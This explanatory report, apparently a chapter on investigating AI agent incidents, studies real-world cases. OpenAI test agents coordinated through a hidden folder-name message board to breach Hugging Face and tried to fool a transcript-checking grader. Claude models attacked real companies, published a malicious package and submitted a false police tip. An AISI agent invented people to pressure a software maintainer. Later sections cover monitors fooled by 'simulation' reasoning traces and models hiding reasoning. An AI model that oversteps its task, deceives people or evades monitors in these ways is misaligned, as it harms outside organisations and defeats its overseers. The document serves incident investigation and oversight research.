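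Late on 4 July, the agents used the server so heavily that it failed. An investigation then showed that they had gained administrator control. OpenAI closed the security hole and set up a new server. It resumed cyber tests on 7 July, believing it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). The next day the agents built another message board, this time by writing messages as folder names.

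The responders to the June alert had found the message board, but OpenAI says in its report that the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognise the board or its significance in early July. The company therefore had the evidence it needed, but the people deciding whether to restart the tests apparently did not understand it. Its significance is easier to see in hindsight, because an agent that probes a network during a hacking test can look like part of the test, and security teams close many alerts that turn out to be harmless.

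An investigator should search old alerts and closed incidents as well as the run logs. A search for the package server's name would have returned the May, June and July events together.

### Choosing which runs to read

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, far more than anyone could study closely. METR's team had two METR staff members and one person from Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and were given more to read on each visit.

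The team began with about 80 transcripts and a partial reconstruction of the message board. OpenAI then added about 200 more transcripts and the full copy of the board. It had chosen these first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address or of the agents' outside base. The team and OpenAI checked who had written a sample of the messages and found that these transcripts contained only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

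For the third visit, OpenAI instead searched for every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the message board's location. The search found 1,196 transcripts, some of which the team already had, and brought the total to about 1,300.

Besides producing a larger set, the second rule covered agents that had used the board for any purpose. A search for signs of an attack mostly finds attackers, so it can't show how many agents had the opportunity to join and declined. With the larger set, METR could report that more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack took hold had joined in. The same percentage calculated from the first set would have meant very little. Even the larger set leaves out the many agents that never found the board.

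The copy of the board had about 20 million entries, of which 1.2 million began with "zz". METR believes the agents adopted this prefix because their usual tool listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, which put "zz" first. Most of these 1.2 million entries were fragments of files, because the agents had to split a file into hundreds or thousands of folder names to send it. After reassembling the fragments, the team counted about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. Counting each "zz" entry as a message would have overstated the number of messages nearly twentyfold.

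They also asked an OpenAI researcher to help check the other 18.8 million entries. Those did not look like deliberate communication, although most seemed to come from agents cheating on tests.

### Putting the events in order

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't recover them within the time and computing power available, so METR's team estimated them.

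Agents sometimes saw the real time while they worked, for example when they asked the computer for the date or received a web page with the time on it. The team used these moments as fixed points and spread the steps between them evenly. If an agent saw the time at t₁ and again n steps later at t₂, the estimated time of step k was:

t₁ + (k/n) × (t₂ − t₁)

Suppose an agent's log shows the time as 10:00 and, ten steps later, as 10:20. Spacing the steps evenly puts the fourth at 10:08. If the second step was a download that took fifteen minutes, the fourth happened after 10:15, more than seven minutes later than estimated.

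The team tested the method by hiding known times one at a time and estimating each from its neighbours. In about 139,000 such tests, the median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8 per cent of estimates were within five minutes. The worst was off by about nine hours. METR acknowledges that these results make the method look more accurate than it is, because known times tend to come in clusters, where estimation is easy. OpenAI also supplied the exact times of 20 actions. For half of these, the team had used times an agent had seen, which were accurate to within seconds. The team's times for the other half were estimates, which were accurate to within a few minutes.

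Comparing the published accounts provides another check. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publishing its own, and the two give similar times for three important events.

| Event | METR | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| An agent posts working Hugging Face credentials, 10 July | About 09:40 | 09:41 |
| A Hugging Face server first reveals internal data, 11 July | About 04:40 | 04:38 |
| An agent first runs its own command on a Hugging Face server, 11 July | About 16:00 | 16:07 |

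The agreement is reassuring, but the two analyses are not fully independent, because METR's data came from OpenAI and OpenAI's analysis drew on METR's. The times are good enough to show that one discovery came hours before another, but not always good enough to show which of two agents had an idea first if both had it within minutes of each other.

### Tracing messages to their authors

The agents chose their own names, often based on their assigned task. One called itself PHASEONE10841, and a later agent with the same task took a similar name. At first METR's team thought "PHASEONE" meant a stage in a large project. They learned on their third visit, with the fuller set of transcripts, that the name referred to an agent, usually the later one, which was coordinating hundreds of others.

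The name on a message was also weak evidence of who wrote it, because any agent could post to the board under any name. On 13 July one agent reported that it had impersonated another by accident. Some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically, but METR found only 429 signed messages by the end of that day.

The team therefore looked in the transcripts for each message's author. They had an AI system search for the exact action that had produced each of 100 random messages. It found the action for 93 and a likely author for six more. The team could also trace an idea forward across the group by finding the agents that had read a message and looking at what they did next.

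For example, early on 9 July PHASEONE10841 found a restricted dataset on Hugging Face and asked on the board whether anyone had credentials. The next morning an agent called 38148c found some and posted them. A day later the same agent discovered how to make a Hugging Face server reveal internal data. Another agent did the same and published instructions. A third read about it and wrote that this mattered more than its current project. It set up a place on the board to organise the work, and hundreds of agents followed.

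Hugging Face's logs could show the intrusions but not this sequence of requests and replies. The sequence matters for prevention because it shows that the agents built the attack on discoveries they shared, so stopping any one agent might have made little difference.

### What only the reasoning traces showed

Within hours of setting up the main board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the correct answer to every ExploitGym task. They could have submitted those answers for perfect scores, so the days of hacking that followed would look pointless in a log of their actions.

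The reasoning traces show that the agents had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring system would examine their transcripts and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. They spent days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not include. A few cryptic messages on the board only hint at the agents' belief.

The traces also suggest that the agents attacked Hugging Face more often because of the test's scoring system than to get its solutions. Hugging Face had inferred from the outside that they wanted to steal the solutions, and OpenAI describes the attack in similar terms. METR's team had an AI system read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most new agents did so. It found that 97 had written about learning how the scoring worked or gaining access to it, and 89 about finding solutions or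 records of earlier attempts. It judged that the scoring system was the main motive for about 60 per cent of the agents, and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30 per cent.

Most of the agents mentioned both aims, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. METR did not check these classifications carefully and found the two motives hard to separate. There is good evidence for the interest in the scoring system but not for the 60–30 split.

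The transcripts also showed how some agents judged the attack. One wrote that "the user only authorizes target server", which excluded Hugging Face's systems. Another noted that the attack was outside its task but continued because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. At least one called the activity malicious and decided to stay out. A search of all the transcripts found that between three and six agents had considered alerting a human, but none did. A log of actions would also have shown that no agent alerted a human, but not how few had considered it.

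As with any reasoning trace, these passages show what the agents wrote, not necessarily why they acted.

### Testing possible causes

A sequence of events suggests causes but doesn't prove them. METR could not run the obvious test, which was to give the research model the same tasks again with one thing changed. Most of the evidence about causes comes from OpenAI's own comparisons.

The impossible tasks are the main suspected cause. No model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent, yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. Impossible tasks may push agents towards cheating, or agents that can't finish may run for longer and have more time to find the board. OpenAI also found that agents with a larger reasoning allowance were more likely to take part. Because OpenAI set the allowance, this finding is closer to an experiment, and it supports the idea that time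 matters. Investigators would have to compare solvable and impossible tasks over runs of equal length to find out whether impossibility has its own effect.

OpenAI also built a new test of how readily a model breaks into systems outside its task. The rate of break-ins could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI used the instructions and surrounding software from its commercial products. This suggests that the test conditions contributed a great deal, but it doesn't show which condition mattered most, because the instructions and the software changed together.

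METR's team learned about one possible cause from an interview, as it wasn't in the July transcripts. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, mainly to learn how the company had assembled the data and what its staff thought of the agents' behaviour. One researcher pointed out that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases. METR couldn't investigate this within the agreed scope. OpenAI later reviewed past training runs and found that agents had sometimes communicated through improvised channels, even without the official collaboration tool, and that training had reinforced this behaviour.

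### Why both teams used AI to read the records

Hugging Face had more than 17,000 events to interpret while it was still repairing its systems. It used AI agents to build the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days, but does not report how often the AI was wrong.

Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked much of the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. Fortune (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. METR's team had similar trouble with filters at OpenAI until OpenAI gave them access to GPT-5.6 Sol without the cyberattack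 filters.

METR had far more to read, and its team had six days on site. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. If the average was two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, someone reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours for one transcript and 130,000 hours for all 1,300, or about 65 years of full-time work.

The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to search the full set of transcripts twelve times, each time for one kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or deceiving people. They had the model explain the context of each passage it flagged and rate the passage's importance from 1 to 5. Other AI agents then read the highest-rated passages and a random selection of the rest, and wrote reports. The work used roughly $400,000 in API credits (prepaid access to the model), which OpenAI provided free. That is about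 $300 per transcript, although the credits also covered work on the messages.

The AI readers wrote well over a thousand pages, and the team could check only some of them. METR describes several mistakes. One reader left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had altered their own transcripts missed one the team already knew about.

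Some errors consistently favoured the agents under investigation. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a harmful change to Hugging Face's code and gave the change a harmless description. The AI reader's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the team asked a second AI reader to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the other agents on the board had approved the change. METR warns that its account may be too charitable to the agents and may exaggerate how well they coordinated.

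Using GPT-5.6 Sol to read the logs made this worse, because it was one of the two models in the attack. Its instances had cooperated with other agents in activity they recognised as outside their task. METR found no case of the model lying in its analysis, but says it could not rule this out and might have missed it. Even an honest model could miss the same things as the agents it was analysing.

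In response to these concerns, METR says that a similar investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available without AI. It also says that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. Both points are convincing, and they justify using AI for the first reading but not relying on the same model for every judgement.

A model from another developer could have re-read a sample of the transcripts on OpenAI's computers, much as Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers. The team could also have hidden invented incidents among the transcripts to measure how many the readers missed. Until someone runs such checks, findings that a person can check against the exact text, such as who posted a certain message, deserve more confidence than estimates of how many agents had a certain motive.

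### Stating what remains uncertain

Even after this work, METR doesn't know why a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators of the attack, stopped at once at about 01:30 on 12 July. It suspects that some outside process ended their runs. Because the agents stopped, nobody can say whether their plans to fool the scoring system would have succeeded.

The extent of the damage was also uncertain for weeks. By 28 July OpenAI had identified four other services that its agents had accessed without permission, and the next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters there could be more (Fortune, 2026). Investigators should therefore state the date up to which an early account is complete, and correct it openly. Hugging Face made such a correction when it clarified that the attack's reported length, about four and a half days, covered the whole campaign it had recovered,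 and that the time inside its own systems was shorter (Dubach, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*).

Even the final reports from METR and OpenAI disagree on some details. Their times for the agent's discovery of the Hugging Face credentials on 10 July are within about a minute of each other, so the time is well established. But METR says the agent found two working credentials, while OpenAI says it found 14, and neither explains the difference. Investigators would need to check the transcript again to settle the number.

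## Can stored runs reveal incidents that nobody noticed?

Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems while it was still going on, so its investigators knew roughly what to look for. Stored runs can also reveal incidents that prompted no alarm or complaint, if someone searches the runs.

The council could run such a search for the payslip error if it had kept the runs. It would first define a suspicious pattern as the word "monthly" in the payslip text and a multiplication by 52 in the calculator call. A program would pick out every run that matched. A slower check, perhaps by an AI model, would throw out accidental matches, such as a weekly payslip that mentions a monthly travel pass. A caseworker would read the remaining runs, and the council would write to the people it had wrongly refused.

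This search is easy because the council already knows what the error looks like. In the summer of 2026, AI developers had to look for cases where an agent did something it shouldn't have, and nobody can write an equally precise rule for that.

### Anthropic's search for break-ins

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began searching its old runs on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face incident. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic found suspicious transcripts on the first day and stopped all its cyber tests. By the next day it had identified three incidents across six runs, the earliest from April.

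In each of them, Claude was playing capture the flag, an exercise in which a model must break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment, the instructions wrongly said that Claude had no internet access.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and accessed a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed the package, including one at a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from that company to gain further access. A research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the target was real.

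Anthropic tried to contact all three organisations on 27 July. By the time it published its account, it had reached two of them, and neither had detected the activity. If Anthropic had deleted the transcripts, they might never have found out.

The July search also missed an incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, explains that the AI agents searching for relevant transcripts had overlooked a set of runs with internet access, so the company did not examine them. Staff found the set in August while collecting material for an outside review by METR. It contained a fourth break-in, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. If Anthropic had deleted its logs after six months, the minimum retention period in the EU's AI Act, the January run would have been gone by August.

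Anthropic then searched far more widely.

| Stage of the September search | Result |
|---|---|
| Transcripts searched | About 481 million |
| Flagged by a first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses | 9.2 million |
| Serious incidents found after Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts | The same four, in seven runs |

Anthropic says the material included its security researchers' transcripts, many other tests, training environments, logs from sub-agents "and more". Customers' conversations are not on the list, so the result doesn't show how often such incidents happen in ordinary use.

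The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* notes that almost no other developer could run a search on this scale, and that legal duties to report an incident begin only when a company knows about it. A company that never searches therefore has less to report, and may look safer than one that does.

### The false tip to Philadelphia police

The September search found no other cases as serious as the four break-ins. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, covers actions that the company considers much less severe. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its web-fetching tool.

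One of the forms belonged to the Philadelphia police. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a page about an unsolved murder. It submitted a tip from an imaginary witness who recalled "seeing someone matching the description" nearby, although the website gave no description of the killer, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

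Anthropic's instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal details, buying things or sending anything destructive, but Bot Mutiny notes that they did not forbid submitting forms. A search for broken instructions could easily have missed this run, since the model arguably hadn't broken any.

According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found the tip only on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, because it had reviewed its cyber tests first and its lower-risk tests last. The company shut down the test that day but did not tell the police until 7 October. The police then found the tip in their records, where their system had marked it as spam and no officer had read it.

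The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic replied that it had told them as soon as it finished its technical review. Starting with the cyber tests was sensible, because those were the most likely to have caused serious harm. The last nine days are harder to defend, because the police needed only the tip's date and text to find it and set it aside, and Anthropic could have sent those on the first day.

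Delay in finding an incident also gives an agent time to repeat it. Novaknown, citing press reports, says that Claude sent 20 incomplete visa applications through a US State Department form, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them. Anthropic might have prevented the August applications if it had promptly found the May application or the July tip.

### Why most alarms are false

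Anthropic's first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9 per cent of the total. About one in 1.3 million of the flagged transcripts belonged to a serious incident. Any filter produces mostly false alarms when its target is rare enough, so this low rate does not mean the scan was especially bad.

The effect depends on how common incidents are (r), the share of them that the filter catches (s), and the share of ordinary runs that it wrongly flags (f). The proportion of flagged runs that are real incidents is then:

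rs / (rs + (1 − r)f)

Suppose that 100 of the 481 million runs contain an incident. A first filter catches 95 per cent of these and wrongly flags 1 per cent of ordinary runs. A second, slower filter reads everything the first one flagged. It also catches 95 per cent of the incidents that reach it, and wrongly passes on only 0.1 per cent of the ordinary runs. (All these rates are invented.)

| Stage | Incidents remaining | Ordinary runs remaining | Real incidents |
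|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 100 | About 481 million | 1 in 4.8 million |
| After the first filter | 95 | About 4.8 million | 1 in 51,000 |
| After the second filter | 90 | About 4,800 | 1 in 54 |

The first filter correctly passes 99 per cent of ordinary runs, but almost all the runs it flags are still ordinary. For half of its flags to be real incidents, it could wrongly flag only about one ordinary run in five million. The second filter makes the job manageable, but still leaves about 4,900 transcripts for people to read. At ten minutes each, which is optimistic for a long run, that would take one full-time reader nearly five months.

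A reviewer who has seen fifty false alarms in a row may well dismiss the next flag too quickly. Something similar happened when Anthropic used automated monitors to find flaws in its models' training environments. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, which left faulty environments in use for longer.

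### What a clean search leaves open

In the invented example, the filters discard ten real incidents along with nearly 481 million ordinary runs. An organisation might look for missed incidents by reading a random sample of the discarded runs, but finding none in the sample would not rule out a large number in the rest. Suppose careful readers check 3,000 runs and find no incidents. If one run in 1,000 contained an incident, the chance of drawing 3,000 clean runs would still be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5 per cent. The readers can therefore be fairly confident only that the rate is below one in 1,000, which across 481 million runs could still mean nearly 481,000 incidents.

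Anthropic's wider search found the four known incidents again, which is some evidence that it worked. But a search that catches only 70 per cent of incidents would find all four about 24 per cent of the time. All four also came from capture-the-flag tests with the same supplier and the same kind of misconfiguration, so finding them again is weak evidence that the search would catch a different kind of incident.

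The table also assumes that the second filter's mistakes are unrelated to the first one's, but a transcript that misleads one filter may mislead the next for the same reason. Anthropic tested whether one of its routine monitors, an AI model that reads transcripts after a run, would have caught the earlier break-ins. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning trace repeatedly described the environment as a simulation and the monitor accepted this. When researchers removed the trace, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

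The monitor caught the research model's break-in only because the model had noticed the harm and written about it in its trace, so removing the trace every time would not solve the problem. Running a filter over each transcript twice, once with the trace and once without it, would have a better chance of catching both kinds of incident.

An organisation can measure some of these misses by planting invented incidents among the real runs. If the search finds 285 out of 300, it probably catches around 95 per cent of incidents like those. The test would reveal little about how well the search finds kinds of incident that nobody thought to invent. Before October, for example, few people would have thought to include a false witness in a murder case.

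### Traces on the public internet

A company that searches its own runs decides what to look for and what to publish. OpenAI reviewed its past training runs after the Hugging Face incident. In September it disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by AI models, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Outside researchers then said that OpenAI's agents had used at least ten sites that the company had not disclosed, The Next Web reported.

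Outsiders can discover unnoticed incidents because agents leave traces on other people's websites. *Incident Investigations*, a list kept by the nonprofit research organisation Transluce, contains several examples. Two involve urlquery, a public service that opens web addresses for its users and reports what it finds. An agent can use a service like this to reach a page indirectly, and the public report remains after the run ends.

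Another investigation found two attempts to use public web services to analyse a recording by the jazz pianist Erroll Garner. The aim was to answer a question from Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used test of AI models. In one attempt, the agent had split its code across 42 web addresses. The investigators could therefore tell what the agent was trying to do and much of how it did it, but they listed the model and operator as unknown. They also listed both as unknown for a series of searches through historical newspapers.

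The task is a poor clue to the operator, because many companies and researchers give their models the same test. A public trace typically contains an address, a time and whatever text the agent put into its request. The model's name, the system instructions and the customer's account are in the operator's records. If the request passed through an intermediary such as urlquery, the website receives the intermediary's address instead of the agent's. Sometimes it is uncertain whether an agent was responsible, since a person with a simple program could leave much the same trace.

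Transluce's list names the models in one case. MiniMax M3 and M2.7, GLM 5 and 5.2, and Grok 4.5 tried to get round restrictions on websites while taking public benchmark tests, though the investigation did not establish that any succeeded. But a model's name does not identify the person or company running it, especially when anyone can download the model, as with GLM 5.2.

Public traces also overrepresent agents that use open services, because they miss those that send something to a private inbox. No outsider could have found the Philadelphia tip from public traces, because it was in the police department's records and in Anthropic's.

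### Finding out in time

Anthropic ran its searches weeks or months after the events. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a similar problem within three days.

| Incident | When it happened (2026) | When the tester found it | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in by an early Opus 4.6 | January | August | Transcripts that the July search had missed |
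| Three other break-ins | From April | By 24 July | Search of 141,006 runs |
| False tip to police | 18 July | 28 September | Review of lower-risk tests |
| Unsanctioned actions in AISI's test | 25 to 28 July | 28 July | Alert about network traffic |

AISI's *Incident Report* describes runs in which AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and staff stopped every run within an hour. They found that an agent had tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. The agent had invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused.

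AISI caught this through general security monitoring and had no live monitoring of the test itself. It acknowledges that purpose-built monitoring could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. The agent had been contacting real people for some of those three days, and the maintainer's caution protected the project more than the alert did.

Before July, Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A random sample can easily miss rare events. Checking a random 10 per cent of the 141,006 runs would have had a 53 per cent chance of missing all six bad ones. Anthropic has since introduced a monitor for its own tests that can block an escape attempt before it happens, end the run and alert a person. By its October report, it had also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could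 confirm that its monitoring worked.

Live monitors also raise false alarms, and these are more disruptive than false alarms in a search of stored runs because they can stop legitimate work. Anthropic doesn't use the cyberattack filters from its commercial products in its cybersecurity tests because they flag so much of what the tests require. If a less sensitive monitor is used, someone still has to search the stored runs for what it misses.

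Investigators can also search stored runs for further incidents after an alert. AISI's alert concerned a single run. Staff then checked all 122 runs of the same challenge, using automated scanning and manual review, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of the ten were among the 43 runs that used Mythos 5. The other used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

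False alarms are much less of a problem in a search like this. With incidents in ten of 122 runs, a filter that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the other 112 would produce about one false alarm, and people could read every flagged transcript in full.

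## Does a record show why the model acted as it did?

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic said its models appeared to have attacked real companies because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. It based this on the models' reasoning traces, which regularly described the internet as simulated. On 9 September, Anthropic wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed", and instead attributed the attacks to biased reasoning and recklessness. It was working from the same transcripts, but had also re-run parts of them with altered evidence to see whether the models would behave differently.

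To find out why a model acted as it did, an investigator can read the reasoning trace, re-run the model, or search a long log for the step where the run went wrong. Researchers have tested how well each method works.

### Testing traces with planted hints

A reasoning trace is faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer. Nobody can check this from the trace alone, so researchers deliberately give the model something that may influence its answer and see whether the trace mentions it.

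*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) did this with multiple-choice questions. The model first answers a question without a hint and picks an answer, such as B. It then gets the same question with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is D. If the model switches to D, Young counts the hint as having influenced it and checks whether the trace acknowledges the hint. The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced runs in which the trace acknowledges the hint.

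Something similar could happen with the rent claim. Suppose the woman's file contains an old caseworker's note, "probably over the limit", which makes the model more likely to refuse her claim. A trace that mentioned only her payslip would look complete but omit the note, which she needs to challenge.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic made this kind of test well known in 2025. They found that, in runs the hint had influenced, it appeared in only 25 per cent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces and 39 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's. Traces without the hint tended to be longer than those with it, so a longer trace is not necessarily more trustworthy.

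Young extended the test to twelve models that anyone can download. In 41,832 runs, hints changed the answer 10,276 times. The faithfulness rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It varied greatly with the kind of hint but little with the size of the model.

| What the hint told the model | Influenced runs whose trace acknowledged it |
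|---|---|
| It gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| A data label marks this answer as correct | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone took this answer from the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

The first row matters for appeals. If a council asked the same system to reconsider a claim and showed it the earlier refusal, that refusal could influence the second decision without appearing in the trace.

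These percentages depend heavily on how researchers measure them. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8 per cent, almost twice the 2025 figure, probably because his hints were more explicit, his criteria were broader and the model may have changed. When he classified the same runs with a second method, the overall rate rose from 69.7 to 82.6 per cent, and the rate for Qwen3.5-27B rose from 68.3 to 98.9 per cent. An expert witness who told a tribunal that a model's traces were "75 per cent faithful" would be claiming far more than these tests support.

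In a rougher count based on keywords, about 87.5 per cent of traces mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6 per cent of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, a model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young suggests that the models suppress the information, but part of the gap may have a simpler cause, since a multiple-choice answer needs little discussion. Either way, a claimant who receives only the final text would miss most of these influences, which is a good reason to store traces despite their faults.

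### What an omission proves

Researchers disagree about what to conclude when a trace leaves out a hint. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that such a trace may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because any short text must leave out most of what happens inside a model. They found that many traces that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness, including more than half for some models. Giving the models more computation also made them mention hints far more often, in up to 90 per cent of cases in some settings.

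In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that a trace is neither necessary nor sufficient for a trustworthy explanation. They still recommend traces for communication and monitoring, as long as nobody treats them as explanations without further checks. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that every trace is faithful.

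Whether the trace is incomplete or unfaithful makes little practical difference to the woman with the rent claim. If the caseworker's note decided her case, neither kind of trace would show her that.

A reviewer can learn more from what a trace includes than from what it leaves out. If the trace for run 2207 reads "weekly pay, so multiply by 52", and the calculator call does so, the reviewing officer has a good lead that she can check against the payslip. If the trace never mentions the caseworker's note, she has learned almost nothing about whether the note mattered.

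Developers can also make traces less reliable when they try to improve them. Ezell and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which researchers penalised models for reasoning about how to cheat on their tasks. Such penalties can lead a model to hide its cheating rather than stop.

### Models that write less down

A trace can show only the reasoning that a model writes out, and recent models can do more reasoning without writing it out. AISI measured this with mathematics problems that models had to solve without written working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The best model AISI had tested before that solved problems estimated to take such a student about six minutes.

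AISI also told models to leave certain content out of their traces. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were following an explicit instruction, the test doesn't show how often they leave things out in ordinary use. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report this work in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* and conclude that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to oversee are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

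OpenAI's researchers found some factors that probably make traces less useful for monitoring. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models reason better without written steps when their base model is better at predicting text, and that some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect. Later training by trial and error, and training on text that other models wrote, can give a model more control over what its trace contains. The researchers call their measures of both abilities imperfect, but they expect traces to become less useful for monitoring as models improve. OpenAI has already reported that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its trace.

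Working out a yearly income takes a person a few seconds, so a model like Astra could easily misread a payslip and refuse a claim without writing down the calculation. This is another reason to have the system state its figures and its rule in the output, where anyone can compare them with the payslip.

### Why the same input can give a different answer

Re-running the model avoids relying on its own explanation. The reviewing officer could give release 4.1 the same payslip, guidance and instructions and see whether it still multiplies by 52. But the model may respond differently even if she keeps everything the same.

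One reason is sampling. A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. At a temperature setting of zero, the software always picks the most probable token, which should make every run identical.

In practice, a record often doesn't show why the model acted as it did, because the way servers do arithmetic can lead the same request to produce different outputs. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the total. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant figures. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds the result to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds another 4. If it first adds the two 4s and then adds 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,010. A server handles many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of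 the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers for each request. The resulting differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, they can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards follows from that token.

In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different responses. The most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gave Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

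The team then rewrote the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of the arithmetic, and all 1,000 responses were identical. The new software was slower, however. In a speed test with a smaller model, its best version took 42 seconds to produce 1,000 short responses, compared with 26 seconds for the standard software. An organisation that runs its own model could accept the slower speed to get repeatable decisions, but one that rents a model over the internet depends on the supplier to make the change.

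A reviewer should compare decisions rather than wording, because outputs can differ in wording without contradicting each other, as the two versions of Feynman's birthplace do. A re-run that refuses the rent claim in slightly different words still matches the original outcome, but one that multiplies by 12 does not.

A bigger problem is that the original model may no longer be available. Suppliers update and retire models, and METR could not re-run the research model from the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had shut it down. Testing a newer model instead can be badly misleading. Anthropic gave several models the Mythos 5 transcript up to the point where Mythos 5 had committed to publishing a malicious package, and let each take the next step. Mythos 5 held back in about 23 per cent of attempts, while Claude Opus 5 held back every time. If the council tested the woman's claim on a newer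 release and got the right answer, it would learn only that that release handles her payslip correctly.

### What repeated re-runs can show

A single re-run with the original model also proves little. Suppose release 4.1 misreads payslips like hers 10 per cent of the time. One re-run would give the right answer nine times out of ten, and the council might conclude that the mistake never happened or that someone had already fixed it. The council would need 29 re-runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the mistake at least once. A first re-run that repeats the mistake is only slightly more informative, because it could happen with an error rate of 10 per cent or 90 per cent.

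Young's hint test has the same weakness. He ran each question only once without a hint, so some of the switches to the hinted answer may have happened by chance. In those cases, a trace that doesn't mention the hint would be accurate.

Repeated re-runs become much more useful when the investigator changes one thing and compares the rates. Suppose the words "Pay period: monthly" are in small print at the top of the payslip, and the officer suspects that the model overlooks them there. She runs the claim 100 times as it was and 100 times with "monthly" moved next to the amount. (These results are invented.)

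| Version of the payslip | Runs | Multiplied by 52 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 30 |
| "Monthly" next to the amount | 100 | 2 |

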